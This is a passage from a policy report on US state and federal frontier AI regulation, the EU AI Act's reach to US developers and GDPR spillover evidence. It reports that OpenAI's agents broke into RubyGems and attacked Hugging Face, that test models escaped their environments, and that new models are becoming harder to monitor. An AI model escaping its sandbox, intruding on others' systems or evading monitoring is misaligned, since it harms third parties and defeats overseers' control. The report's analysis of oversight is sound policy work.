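Utah's case is more relevant to hedging because it involved a frontier safety bill. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who later spoke against a federal freeze on state laws, proposed requiring the largest developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. His bill also included state protections for whistleblowers. In February 2026, the White House told state lawmakers that it opposed the bill and called it "unfixable". Utah lawmakers then withdrew it.

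The White House probably played a large part in the Utah bill's failure. Republicans control the state's legislature, and few of them gain anything by defying a Republican president over a technical bill. But bills often die in Utah's 45-day session without White House pressure, and no one can know whether this one would otherwise have passed.

The bill failed despite its child protection rules. Under Executive Order 14365, the administration's proposal to Congress should leave state child safety laws alone, but this exemption applies only to the proposal. The White House still opposed the state bill, which covered both children and frontier models.

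The method worked much less well on states run by Democrats. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. Illinois then passed the strictest of the three acts almost unanimously. California, which already had its own law, sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the case. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*, a survey published after the order, describes the national picture.

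Pressure may still affect what states choose to regulate. Tyler Thompson, a Denver lawyer quoted in the Stateline report, expects them to focus on subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes, companion chatbots and children's safety. If he is right, the three frontier laws could survive while few other states pass similar ones. Laws on the bipartisan subjects may be valuable, but they would not replace federal reports on dangerous capabilities.

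### Why no federal suit has followed

As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by then.

The missing Commerce list is one possible reason. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* describes a sequence in which Commerce identifies laws and may then refer them to the task force. But the order also lets the attorney general challenge laws not on the list, and the department joined the Colorado case without a list. The delay may have slowed a suit against California but did not prevent it.

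The lack of a willing plaintiff probably matters more. In Colorado the Justice Department joined a case xAI had already started, and Jung expects the department to struggle more with cases it brings alone. A company that has to comply with a law can easily show that the law harms it, but the federal government has to identify an interest of its own.

Few frontier developers seem eager to help challenge the state acts. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, and Anthropic has argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly", with doubts resolved in favour of the states. A company that already publishes a framework would gain little by overturning SB 53, and it would have to explain publicly why it objected to reporting dangerous incidents. xAI is the most likely exception, since it has already sued Colorado.

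The government's arguments are also weaker against California than against Colorado. Equal protection and the FTC's theory do not apply, and the commerce argument is doubtful after *Ross*. That leaves compelled speech, on which the government could win in part but could also lose. If California won, every other state could learn from the ruling how to write a law that survives. An administration that mainly wants to discourage new laws may therefore do better to leave its threat untested in court.

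The federal government's priorities also changed during 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a preemption law. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a federal suit against an incident-reporting law would have been awkward to defend, especially once Trump signed an accord in September that called for companies to get outside audits.

The Justice Department merged its AI Litigation Task Force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force through an internal memorandum of 13 October. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the new body coordinates criminal and civil cases across the department, focusing on misuse of AI by foreign governments, criminal groups and fraudsters. The old task force's only job was to challenge state laws, but the published list of the new one's tasks does not mention this separately.

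The Justice Department still has the option to litigate. Its new task force took over its predecessor's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, and coordinates civil suits that the department brings. The New York and Illinois acts take effect in January. Developers that object to them will then have a stronger basis for suing, and the department could join any such suit.

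## How the EU AI Act reaches US developers

Congress cannot preempt a European law, and the Justice Department cannot ask an American court to strike one down. The European Union has no general authority over a company in San Francisco, but it can set rules that the company must follow to sell to Europeans, wherever it makes the product. Lawyers call this extraterritorial reach.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses this method for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into other businesses' products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models.

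### What brings a US company under the act

The act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Under the act's definitions, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A US developer can therefore come under the act by selling access to a bank in Frankfurt or offering a free chatbot in Spain.

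If a company builds its own model into a product such as a chatbot and offers the product in Europe, the model counts as being on the market too, even if the company keeps the model itself private. This is set out in Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there, a role that the law firm Freshfields links to the act's reach beyond Europe.

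Article 53 applies to nearly all these models and mostly requires documentation. A provider must keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model, and give the file to the AI Office on request. It must tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The safety duties are in Article 55, which covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the cutoff in the three state laws. A company can contest the presumption. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users or the model's access to tools, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. There is no revenue threshold,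 so a start-up with little income has the same duties as Google. Article 55 requires a provider to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial (red-team) testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and offensive hacking, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They also include manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the state laws on frontier models leave out.

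Article 52 restores some of the advance notice that Biden's order required and no state law provides. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. Developers reserve computing power long before a large training run ends, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished. Biden's order also covered computing clusters, the ownership of model weights and smaller biological models.

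The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than 18 months after Trump revoked the Biden order. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025). The extra time matters little for frontier models because developers replace their best models within months. The EU has postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

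### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risk but doesn't define how much risk may remain. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to supply the detail, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has every duty in the act and must show compliance another way.

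The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter, which asks for the following:

1. The company writes a framework that explains how it will assess risk and how much risk it will accept.
2. It identifies the risks of a particular model, always including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.
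3. It tests the model and compares the results with the limits in its framework. If the risk is unacceptable, it may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has brought the risk down.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its test results and reasoning, by the time the model goes on sale.
5. It keeps monitoring the model after release and updates the report when the risks change.

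The Code also usually requires outside evaluators to test the model. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has called outside testing an obligation of the AI Act. Strictly, the act requires evaluation, and the requirement to use outsiders comes from the Code, so a company that hasn't signed the Code has more room to argue that its own tests are enough.

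As in California, the company sets its own limits on risk. But Article 55 also requires it to reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office can object that the limits are too lax, which California cannot do. The public learns less from the European system than from California's because companies send much of the material to the AI Office in confidence, as they used to do with their reports to the Commerce Department.

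The Code is also stricter about stolen weights. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights. In the earlier example of weights stolen on 1 March 2027, no state law required an incident report at first. If that developer had signed the Code and sold the model in Europe, its first report to the AI Office would be due by 6 March. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

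OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code, as Arab 48 reports. Amazon and IBM also signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter that summer, the part that matters most for a hedge. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

Meta is still bound by Article 55 despite refusing to sign the Code of Practice, but the AI Office has fewer commitments to check it against. If a signatory ignores its commitments, the Office can use that as evidence that the company has not met its legal duties. For Meta, the Office must first decide what counts as adequate compliance.

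### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. It has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025, and the European Commission describes these as "a first tool of choice". If they fail, the formal powers follow a rough sequence:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information. It must explain the legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
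2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model and bring in independent experts.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to comply with its duties or add safeguards. It can also make the company restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
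4. Under Article 101, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) sets out.

A fine can also come much earlier, because refusing a request for information or giving a misleading answer is an offence in itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

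The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The state laws on frontier models include no equivalent power to withdraw a model.

### The record since August 2026

The first formal requests went out in late August, though lawyers give different dates. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

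In one set of requests, on safety, the Commission asked how companies secured their models, whether they let outsiders evaluate them and how they monitored them after release. Another set dealt with copyright and training data. News reports often mention requests to more than 30 companies, but Mondaq links that number to the second set, which went to companies that had not published training-data summaries. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions.

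According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, despite the title, providers of general-purpose models can be fined for ignoring a request, whereas a business need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot.

That summer's escapes by AI agents soon became the main subject. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 experts to discuss loss of control. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

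It is unclear whether the AI Office sent anything new in October, because the questions Virkkunen described that month, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, match those sent in August. "Investigating" may also be too strong a word. In November, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could open investigations later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

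On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves, Diário de Notícias reported in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

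Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, in which case even an honest developer would report too little.

In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a platform that distributes software packages, but the case became public only in September. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said that the agents had used RubyGems only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal incident report.

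Whether this broke the law depends on how serious the incident was, and Euractiv noted that the act is not entirely clear on this. OpenAI could argue that a four-day interruption at a software platform was not serious. The AI Office could reply that OpenAI signed the Code, under which cyberattacks are a reason to report within five days. If the Office never decides, other developers will have little reason to report borderline cases.

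The Commission appears to have taken no further formal step against a frontier developer by early December. Uuk described it on 24 November as still gathering information. On 2 December the EU began applying a new ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, and the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps under a different law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Neither action concerned frontier safety. California, whose AI law gives it much weaker powers, had already sued OpenAI by then.

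### A model sold in Europe

Suppose a US company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and plans to sell access to it in France from March 2027. The model falls below the cutoff in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, so if the company has trained nothing larger, it has no duties under those laws. It still has the full set of safety duties under the EU AI Act.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations. Before launch it needs a technical file, a summary of its training data, test results and adequate safeguards. If it has signed the Code, it must also send the AI Office its report on the model. Releasing the weights under an open licence would not exempt it from the documentation requirements, because the act's exemptions for open models exclude those with systemic risk. If the AI Office later finds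 the safeguards inadequate, the Commission can have the model withdrawn from the whole EU.

This is the case the drafters had in mind, and there is little dispute about it.

### A model used only inside a US company

Suppose the company trains a more powerful model and keeps it for its own engineers in California, who use it to write software and run experiments. The company never offers the model to a customer, so it hasn't placed the model on the EU market.

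Recital 97, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, can be used to argue that the act applies anyway. It exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Read alone, that clause would cover every powerful model in the world, but the passage begins with companies that build a model into a product they offer in Europe. A recital also can't create a duty that the law's articles lack, though it can help a court interpret them.

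The argument is stronger if the company has an office in Dublin whose staff use the model. The act also covers putting an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for one's own use within the EU. But if the model never leaves California, the act probably doesn't reach it.

A later sale in Europe would change a developer's duties for a model it had kept in-house. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A company that expects to sell a model in Europe therefore has a reason to assess its risks before release. That reason doesn't apply to a company that plans to keep its best model in-house, and the AI Office may never learn that the model exists.

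California's confidential summaries of risks from internal use cover this gap better, so the two laws complement each other here.

### A model under test that reaches European systems

In the last scenario, the company is testing an unreleased model in the United States when the model escapes the test environment and breaks into a server in Europe. The law is least settled in this case, and the incidents of summer 2026 made the question urgent.

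According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told journalists that the Commission will not apply the act's rules during testing. The official said the act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier likewise said the act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

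The lawyers base their objection on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The duties begin when a company supplies a model for commercial use, and a company does not supply a model when its agent breaks into a server. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is "product legislation" and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the act, say that the current rules do not cover testing and want the gap closed.

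The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", the one promising phrase the Commission could use to reach an agent loose on the internet. An accidental break-in fits the phrase poorly, though, because the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, meant to gather data and check that the system complies with the law.

The lawyers have the better argument about unreleased models on the text alone. The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, because a European hospital would suffer the same damage from an unreleased model as from a released one. That might persuade a court, but a company facing a large fine would have good reason to litigate the question.

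The Hugging Face case may be easier for the Commission than this example. OpenAI was testing two models, one unreleased and one that Europeans could already buy. The exclusion covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it would not obviously protect OpenAI's use of the released model. The AI Office could build its case on that model and avoid the harder question about the unreleased one. It could also ask whether OpenAI kept its promises under the Code, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares.

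Other European laws apply regardless, including those Pandit points to on cybersecurity and data protection, but they mostly deal with damage after it has happened. They don't require a developer to assess a model's dangers beforehand, and a hedge is supposed to preserve that assessment.

### What the act cannot secure

A company can avoid most of the act by staying out of the EU market. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, although its main concern was data protection law. There does not seem to be a clear case of a developer withholding a frontier model because of the AI Act's safety duties. The European market is large, so a delayed launch is more likely than a permanent absence. The AI Office would have little power over the model during the delay, while Americans were already using it.

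An order to withdraw a model has the same weakness. It protects Europeans, but the provider can keep selling the model in the United States unless it decides that offering one version worldwide is cheaper. Pandit also warns that a provider can shut down the model and switch to a different one.

The US government can also keep a model out of Europe. It restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency could test the model only after months of negotiation, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. A European official said this could happen again. The restrictions may have been sensible, but they kept European officials from examining one of the models that worried them most until the US government allowed it. That is a problem for a rule meant to work even if US federal policy fails.

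Even for models on sale in Europe, the AI Office relies heavily on what developers tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, argues that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Its supporters, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself, and the Commission to move from asking questions to evaluating models.

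The letter is right that a company can underestimate its training compute, miss the threshold and never notify anyone. Virkkunen's admission about the press shows a similar problem with incidents. Unlike California under SB 53, however, the AI Office has the legal power to access a model and test it, although there is no public example yet of it having done so.

Testing frontier models takes skilled people. The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. A report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation that also backed the open letter, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare. The shortage is worse than these figures suggest. They are not directly comparable, because the 125 staff cover all of the Office's work, including copyright complaints and policies to promote AI in European industry.

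The Office can partly compensate by hiring independent experts and consulting its scientific panel. They can help it judge the reports it receives, but it would still need another way to learn about incidents that no company has reported.

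## What privacy law shows about firms applying a stricter rule everywhere

The EU's AI rules protect Americans only indirectly, when a developer keeps the safeguards it needs for the European market in the version it sells in the United States. Companies faced the same choice under privacy law several years earlier, and researchers have measured what the companies did.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people in Europe the right to see, correct and erase the data a company holds about them, and to move it to another service. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's Consumer Privacy Act followed in January 2020, with narrower rights to see and delete data and to stop its sale. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Americans in states without their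 own law get these rights only if companies choose to offer them.

The federal government has never had a general privacy law, so state and foreign laws filled a gap rather than preserving protections it had withdrawn. Privacy is still the best evidence of how companies treat Americans when only a state or foreign government requires stronger protections.

### Why a company might follow a rule it could ignore

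The Brussels effect is the spread of an EU rule beyond Europe because companies find it cheaper to follow one worldwide standard than several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named it in 2012. The California effect is the same process starting from California. In the usual example, carmakers are said to have built cars for the whole country to California's emission limits to avoid making two versions.

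*Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) points out that David Vogel, the political scientist usually credited with the older term "California effect", used it to describe companies that already had to meet a strict rule in one place and so lobbied for similar rules elsewhere. OpenAI's support for the three state AI acts as the basis of a national standard looks more like Vogel's version than Bradford's.

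Bradford sets five conditions for the EU to have this influence:

- its market is large enough that companies will not give it up;
- it has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules;
- it chooses strict rules;
- the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as European consumers;
- companies cannot cheaply follow the rule in Europe and ignore it elsewhere, which Bradford calls nondivisibility.

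The last condition depends on whether keeping separate systems costs a company more than it would gain by treating Americans less strictly. A stricter European rule can therefore do less for Americans than a moderate one, because it can raise that gain. Suppose a company would spend $3 million a year on separate systems for American and European data, and looser treatment of Americans would earn it $2 million. It will give everyone the European protections. If the EU then adds a duty that raises the possible gain to $5 million, the company will separate its users, and Americans may lose protections they already had.

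Companies also extend a rule to attract customers or to persuade politicians at home that no new law is needed. Whatever their motive, they do so voluntarily and can stop. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls this a de facto Brussels effect. When a government copies the foreign law, compliance becomes mandatory, and the paper calls this a de jure Brussels effect. The de jure effect is much more useful as a hedge because the copy stays in force if the EU repeals the original, while a company that extended the rule only to save money would then have no reason to keep following it.

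### What researchers found after 2018

*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) reports the most optimistic result. It compared the privacy policies that companies showed to American and European users, and found that 75% of the companies used the same policy for both. That fits the theory that companies want to avoid the cost of running two standards.

In an interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, Davis and Marotta-Wurgler said the 177 firms in the study were more likely to offer Americans the European terms that cost little to honour. The best predictor of whether a firm offered Americans European terms was a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggested that European staff persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. Davis cautioned that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR, and that compliance was imperfect in Europe too.

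Frankenreiter was more sceptical. He tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019, including 357 of the most visited in the United States. Between April and July 2018, half of the American sites rewrote at least a tenth of their policy, while about 6% had done so the previous winter. But much of the new text gave Americans no added protection. He checked 150 American sites against nine GDPR requirements, and in October 2018 the average policy met 3.0 of them for European visitors and 1.2 for Americans. Only ten sites met more than half of the requirements for Americans.

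He also tested whether cost explained why some sites treated everyone alike. If it did, small websites should have been the most likely to do so, because they have fewer users to spread the cost of a second system across. Among 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, the larger ones were more likely to give everyone the same rights, and the share of European visitors made no clear difference. Dating and adult sites were also especially likely to do so, probably because their customers care about discretion. The sample is small, but the result counts against cost as the main explanation.

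Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, studied the behavior of 110,706 websites rather than their promises. From May 2017 to November 2018, they recorded which outside services, such as advertising and analytics firms, each site contacted when its homepage loaded. Those contacts can pass on visitors' data, especially when the outside service sets a cookie, a small file that identifies the visitor's device. The table shows the immediate change when the GDPR took effect.

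| Website and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside services contacted | Outside services that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU site, EU audience | Yes | -7.6% | -10.4% |
| EU site, non-EU audience | Yes | -4.9% | -6.5% |
| Non-EU site, EU audience | Yes | -4.5% | -7.0% |
| Non-EU site, non-EU audience | No | -2.2% | -3.1% |

The last row is the evidence for a Brussels effect. The fall is real but small, since the sites the GDPR didn't cover contacted about 15 outside services on average, and a 2.2% fall is a third of one service. It was also brief, and by November 2018 these sites were contacting far more services than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies returned to its old level by October, then fell again at about the time Apple and Firefox released browsers that blocked tracking cookies.

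Some of the sites in that row may have been subject to the GDPR. Peukert and colleagues identified European audiences by web address, language and traffic data, but they had traffic data for fewer than half of the sites. They could therefore have misclassified an English-language site with some European readers as not subject to the GDPR, which would make the law's effect on sites it didn't cover look larger than it was.

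### Why the studies disagree

A company can publish the same privacy policy everywhere and still give users different rights. In 2018 Pinterest's American policy listed rights to see, correct and delete data, but offered them only to users in Europe. Counting matching texts would include this as a case of a European rule being applied in America, but Frankenreiter's scoring would not. The 75% figure is therefore compatible with his much lower scores, particularly since a policy used everywhere can also comply poorly everywhere.

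Whether a company applies a rule everywhere also depends on the type of duty. A company can easily limit a right to deletion to Europeans, because it can check where people live when they ask. Changes to the website itself are harder to limit, since removing an advertising firm's code from a page usually removes it for every visitor. Frankenreiter acknowledges that his method misses such changes, which Peukert and colleagues measured. Neither study had a group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected, so the evidence for the GDPR's influence in both is mainly timing.

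It is harder to tell why having a European office matters. European lawyers inside the company may have influenced its policies, as Marotta-Wurgler thinks. But the GDPR can also protect people outside the EU when a company handles their data through a European establishment, so some firms may have extended the rules to them because they thought they had to. This second explanation is less likely because Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no support for fear of sanctions as the cause.

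For AI, the behaviour of the largest firms is more relevant than the average. According to Frankenreiter, four of the five biggest online services, including Google and Facebook, applied their GDPR policies worldwide. Frontier AI developers are also few, large and closely watched, so an average over hundreds of websites probably understates how likely they are to apply a stricter rule everywhere. Frankenreiter suggests that the big services may have wanted to convince American officials that new laws were unnecessary. If so, firms have the least reason to do this when the federal government already opposes new laws, which is also when a hedge is needed.

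Not every large firm extended the rules, and those that did kept some freedom. Amazon gave Europeans a new policy and left its American one unchanged. Airbnb let all its users request deletion in April 2018, but by January 2019 it promised full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". Facebook had one worldwide policy but switched on facial recognition automatically for users outside Europe. That decision became part of the misconduct behind its $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. A promise a company makes because of a European law can therefore become enforceable in the United States, if an American agency is willing to enforce it.

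Enforcement also affects how much a law achieves in its own territory. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports on a comparison of online tracking under different privacy laws. Websites tracked people almost as much where regulators were inactive as they would have with no law at all. This was clearest in Brazil. Johnson (2024), a review of economic research on the GDPR, likewise cites several studies in which the law's effects varied with how strict companies thought their national regulator was.

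### How California's privacy law affected Congress

California's privacy act influenced other governments more than companies' voluntary changes might suggest. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran found in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* that more than half of the states considered broad privacy bills or set up task forces within about a year. They argue that California did more than Europe to cause this. In *Global Data Privacy*, Schwartz (2019) similarly questions whether market power alone explains the spread of EU privacy law abroad, and emphasizes the EU's negotiations with other governments.

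About twenty states now have general privacy laws. Many of them followed Virginia's 2021 act, which is easier on business than California's, so the idea of a privacy law spread further than California's level of protection did. With frontier AI laws, by contrast, New York and Illinois have so far borrowed California's text and added to it.

California also influenced the terms of federal bills. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have displaced most state privacy laws, with exceptions such as Illinois's biometric data law, and would have let California's privacy agency enforce the federal rules. Both votes against came from California Democrats. In September House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, objected that the bill did not guarantee the protections her state already had, and it never reached the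 House floor.

A bipartisan successor, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, would also have displaced most state laws, and California officials opposed it too. The committee cancelled a planned vote that June after House Republican leaders objected. Besides the dispute over preemption, the two parties disagreed about letting individuals sue companies, and civil rights groups withdrew their support when the sponsors removed protections against discrimination. In February 2025 Republicans on the committee formed a working group to draft another bill.

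California's law therefore made federal legislation harder to pass in the form its sponsors wanted, because it set a minimum that the state's representatives would not give up. Davis told NYU Law that voluntary compliance with the GDPR might make a federal law easier to pass, since companies would already be following similar rules, or it might persuade people that they no longer needed one.

State privacy laws have had mixed results as a hedge. Californians kept their protections through two attempts at preemption, but Congress gave no protections to people in states without a privacy law. The frontier AI acts spread their benefits more widely, because people in other states can also read the safety frameworks that California requires companies to publish.

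### Which AI duties would spread

The EU meets Bradford's first condition for AI because its market is too valuable for most developers to abandon. It also meets her strictness condition, since the AI Act covers smaller models than the state laws and requires companies to reduce risk as well as describe it. Its capacity to enforce is less certain because the AI Office has a small staff and a short record.

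The condition that the target cannot move is only partly met. European customers stay where they are, but a developer can keep its most advanced model for internal use in California, where the EU act probably does not apply. A website has no comparable option, because it needs visitors to make money.

Whether a company can limit compliance to Europe depends on the duty:

| What the EU requires | Can a company do it only for Europe? | Likely effect for Americans |
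|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities | No, if both markets use the same model | Useful if the company acts on the results everywhere |
| Protecting a model's weights | Hardly, because a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy | Almost the same protection |
| Reducing risk through changes to training | Only by training a second version | The same protection, unless the company pays for that version |
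| Reducing risk through filters on users' requests | Yes, by account or location | Depends on the company's choice |
| Reporting incidents to the AI Office | Yes | Little direct benefit, because the reports are confidential |
| Withdrawing an unsafe model | Yes | Possibly none |

Suppose a developer tests a new model to meet European rules and finds that it gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon. The test cost $5 million, and its result applies equally in the United States. The developer could retrain the model, which would protect everyone, or add a filter that blocks most questions about pathogens. The filter might annoy paying researchers and lose the company $20 million a year in American sales, while limiting it to Europe might cost only $1 million. The company would then have a strong financial reason to filter only European accounts and knowingly leave the danger in place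 in the United States.

The company has good reasons not to do that. If someone in America used the model in an attack, the European test would be evidence that the company had known of the danger. California could also act if the decision broke the company's own framework. Both pressures come from American law, so the European rule protects Americans best when a state can use the information it produces.

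Timing can also lead a company to treat the two markets differently. It could start selling a model in the United States in March and finish its European tests in June. The same tests would eventually serve both markets, but Americans would have used the model for three months before the tests were finished.

Models with freely downloadable weights are harder to split by region, because the developer cannot use account controls to keep one version for Europe and another for America. It can still set regional limits in the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withheld rights to the models from companies based in the EU but allowed Europeans to use products that others built with them.

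### The 2022 forecast and the record since

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal and ChatGPT had not been released. They tentatively expected companies to apply parts of the act outside the EU and other governments to adopt parts of it in their own laws. They thought companies were most likely to extend the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, that large American technology firms offer.

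Alex Engler was more doubtful in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect*. He expected the act to matter abroad for some products and online platforms, but did not think Europe alone would set a comprehensive world standard. Neither forecast has been fully tested, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models, which were not in the 2021 proposal, took effect first.

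On those duties, the evidence is fairly consistent with developers using one standard across jurisdictions. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and there is no clear example of an American developer publishing a strict safety framework for Europe and a looser one for the United States. But the practice is not universal even within a company, since Anthropic keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

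A shared framework could strengthen the hedge in a way that privacy policies did not. If a company writes one document for both California and the EU, California may be able to use SB 53 to enforce commitments the company made for Europe, even if the AI Office does nothing. That possibility gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the European commitments in a separate document.

It is much harder to show that European law caused the frameworks, since companies had promised them at the Seoul summit in 2024, before SB 53 or the Code existed. A common standard can also lead companies to weaken their practices, as seems to have happened when Microsoft made its framework reviews less frequent.

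Developers can release products by region when they want to, and some have launched later in the EU than elsewhere. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months after opening it to most of the world, because Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in February 2025, nearly three months after its American launch. Both delays came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so they don't show how companies respond to those duties.

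The clearest regional difference in 2026, limited access to Mythos abroad, came from the US government rather than the AI Act's safety rules.

The more important comparison is between the same model's safeguards in the two markets. Researchers could test this by repeatedly sending identical dangerous requests from American and European accounts over time, much as the privacy researchers compared websites before and after the GDPR. No such study seems to have been published. For now, the evidence that Europe's rules protect American users of AI consists mainly of documents, and in privacy law the documents made companies look more generous to Americans than they were.

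## US trade pressure on European rules

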